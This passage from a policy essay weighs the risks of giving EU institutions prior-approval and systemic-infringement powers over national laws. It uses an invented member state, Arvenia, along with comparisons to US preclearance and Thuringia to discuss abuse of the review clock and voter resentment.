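Even if the changes survived, many people would question them because an elected parliament would have to wait for permission from officials its voters can't remove. The European Conservative's *The Founding Lie of EU Centralisation* objects that the Court has made its own powers "practically unlimited" by relying directly on Article 2. The European Conservative is partisan, but *L'histoire sans fin des valeurs européennes* (2026), a scholarly article on the April judgment, also finds the Court's dominant position in tension with the balance between the EU and national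 constitutions. Prior approval is easier to defend than a broad review of values because Article 5 lists the permitted uses.

The powers could also hurt governments that have done nothing wrong. Suppose Arvenia's neighbour wants live scanning only to find missing children, which Article 5 allows. A Commission that dislikes the neighbour's politics could ask for more information on Day 59, which would restart the clock, and then do it again. The law would need to allow only one such request, limit the review to the conditions in Article 5 and let the government appeal quickly.

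Systemic infringement actions carry a bigger risk of this kind. A government that merges two regulators, cuts their budget in a recession and appoints a party member to run the result may have broken no law, and many respectable governments have done all three. A lawyer in Brussels could still present these steps as a pattern. The high threshold for Article 2 that Rossi defends in her SIEPS analysis should help, since a budget cut isn't structural legislation that causes serious and systematic violations.

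Resentment is the hardest problem to avoid. In the invented case, the Commission rejects Arvenia's law 30 days before the election, and the government can tell voters until election day that Brussels is protecting rioters. American voters reacted similarly against preclearance. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Rising Tide of Populism Raises Questions About the Invulnerability of Germany's* (2024) reports the same worry about Thuringia, where safeguards introduced against one party might feed its stories about a hostile elite. Applying the approval rule to all 27 countries from the start would weaken that accusation. But Finland and Portugal would then also have to submit their police laws and wait 60 days, and their governments would have to vote for that.
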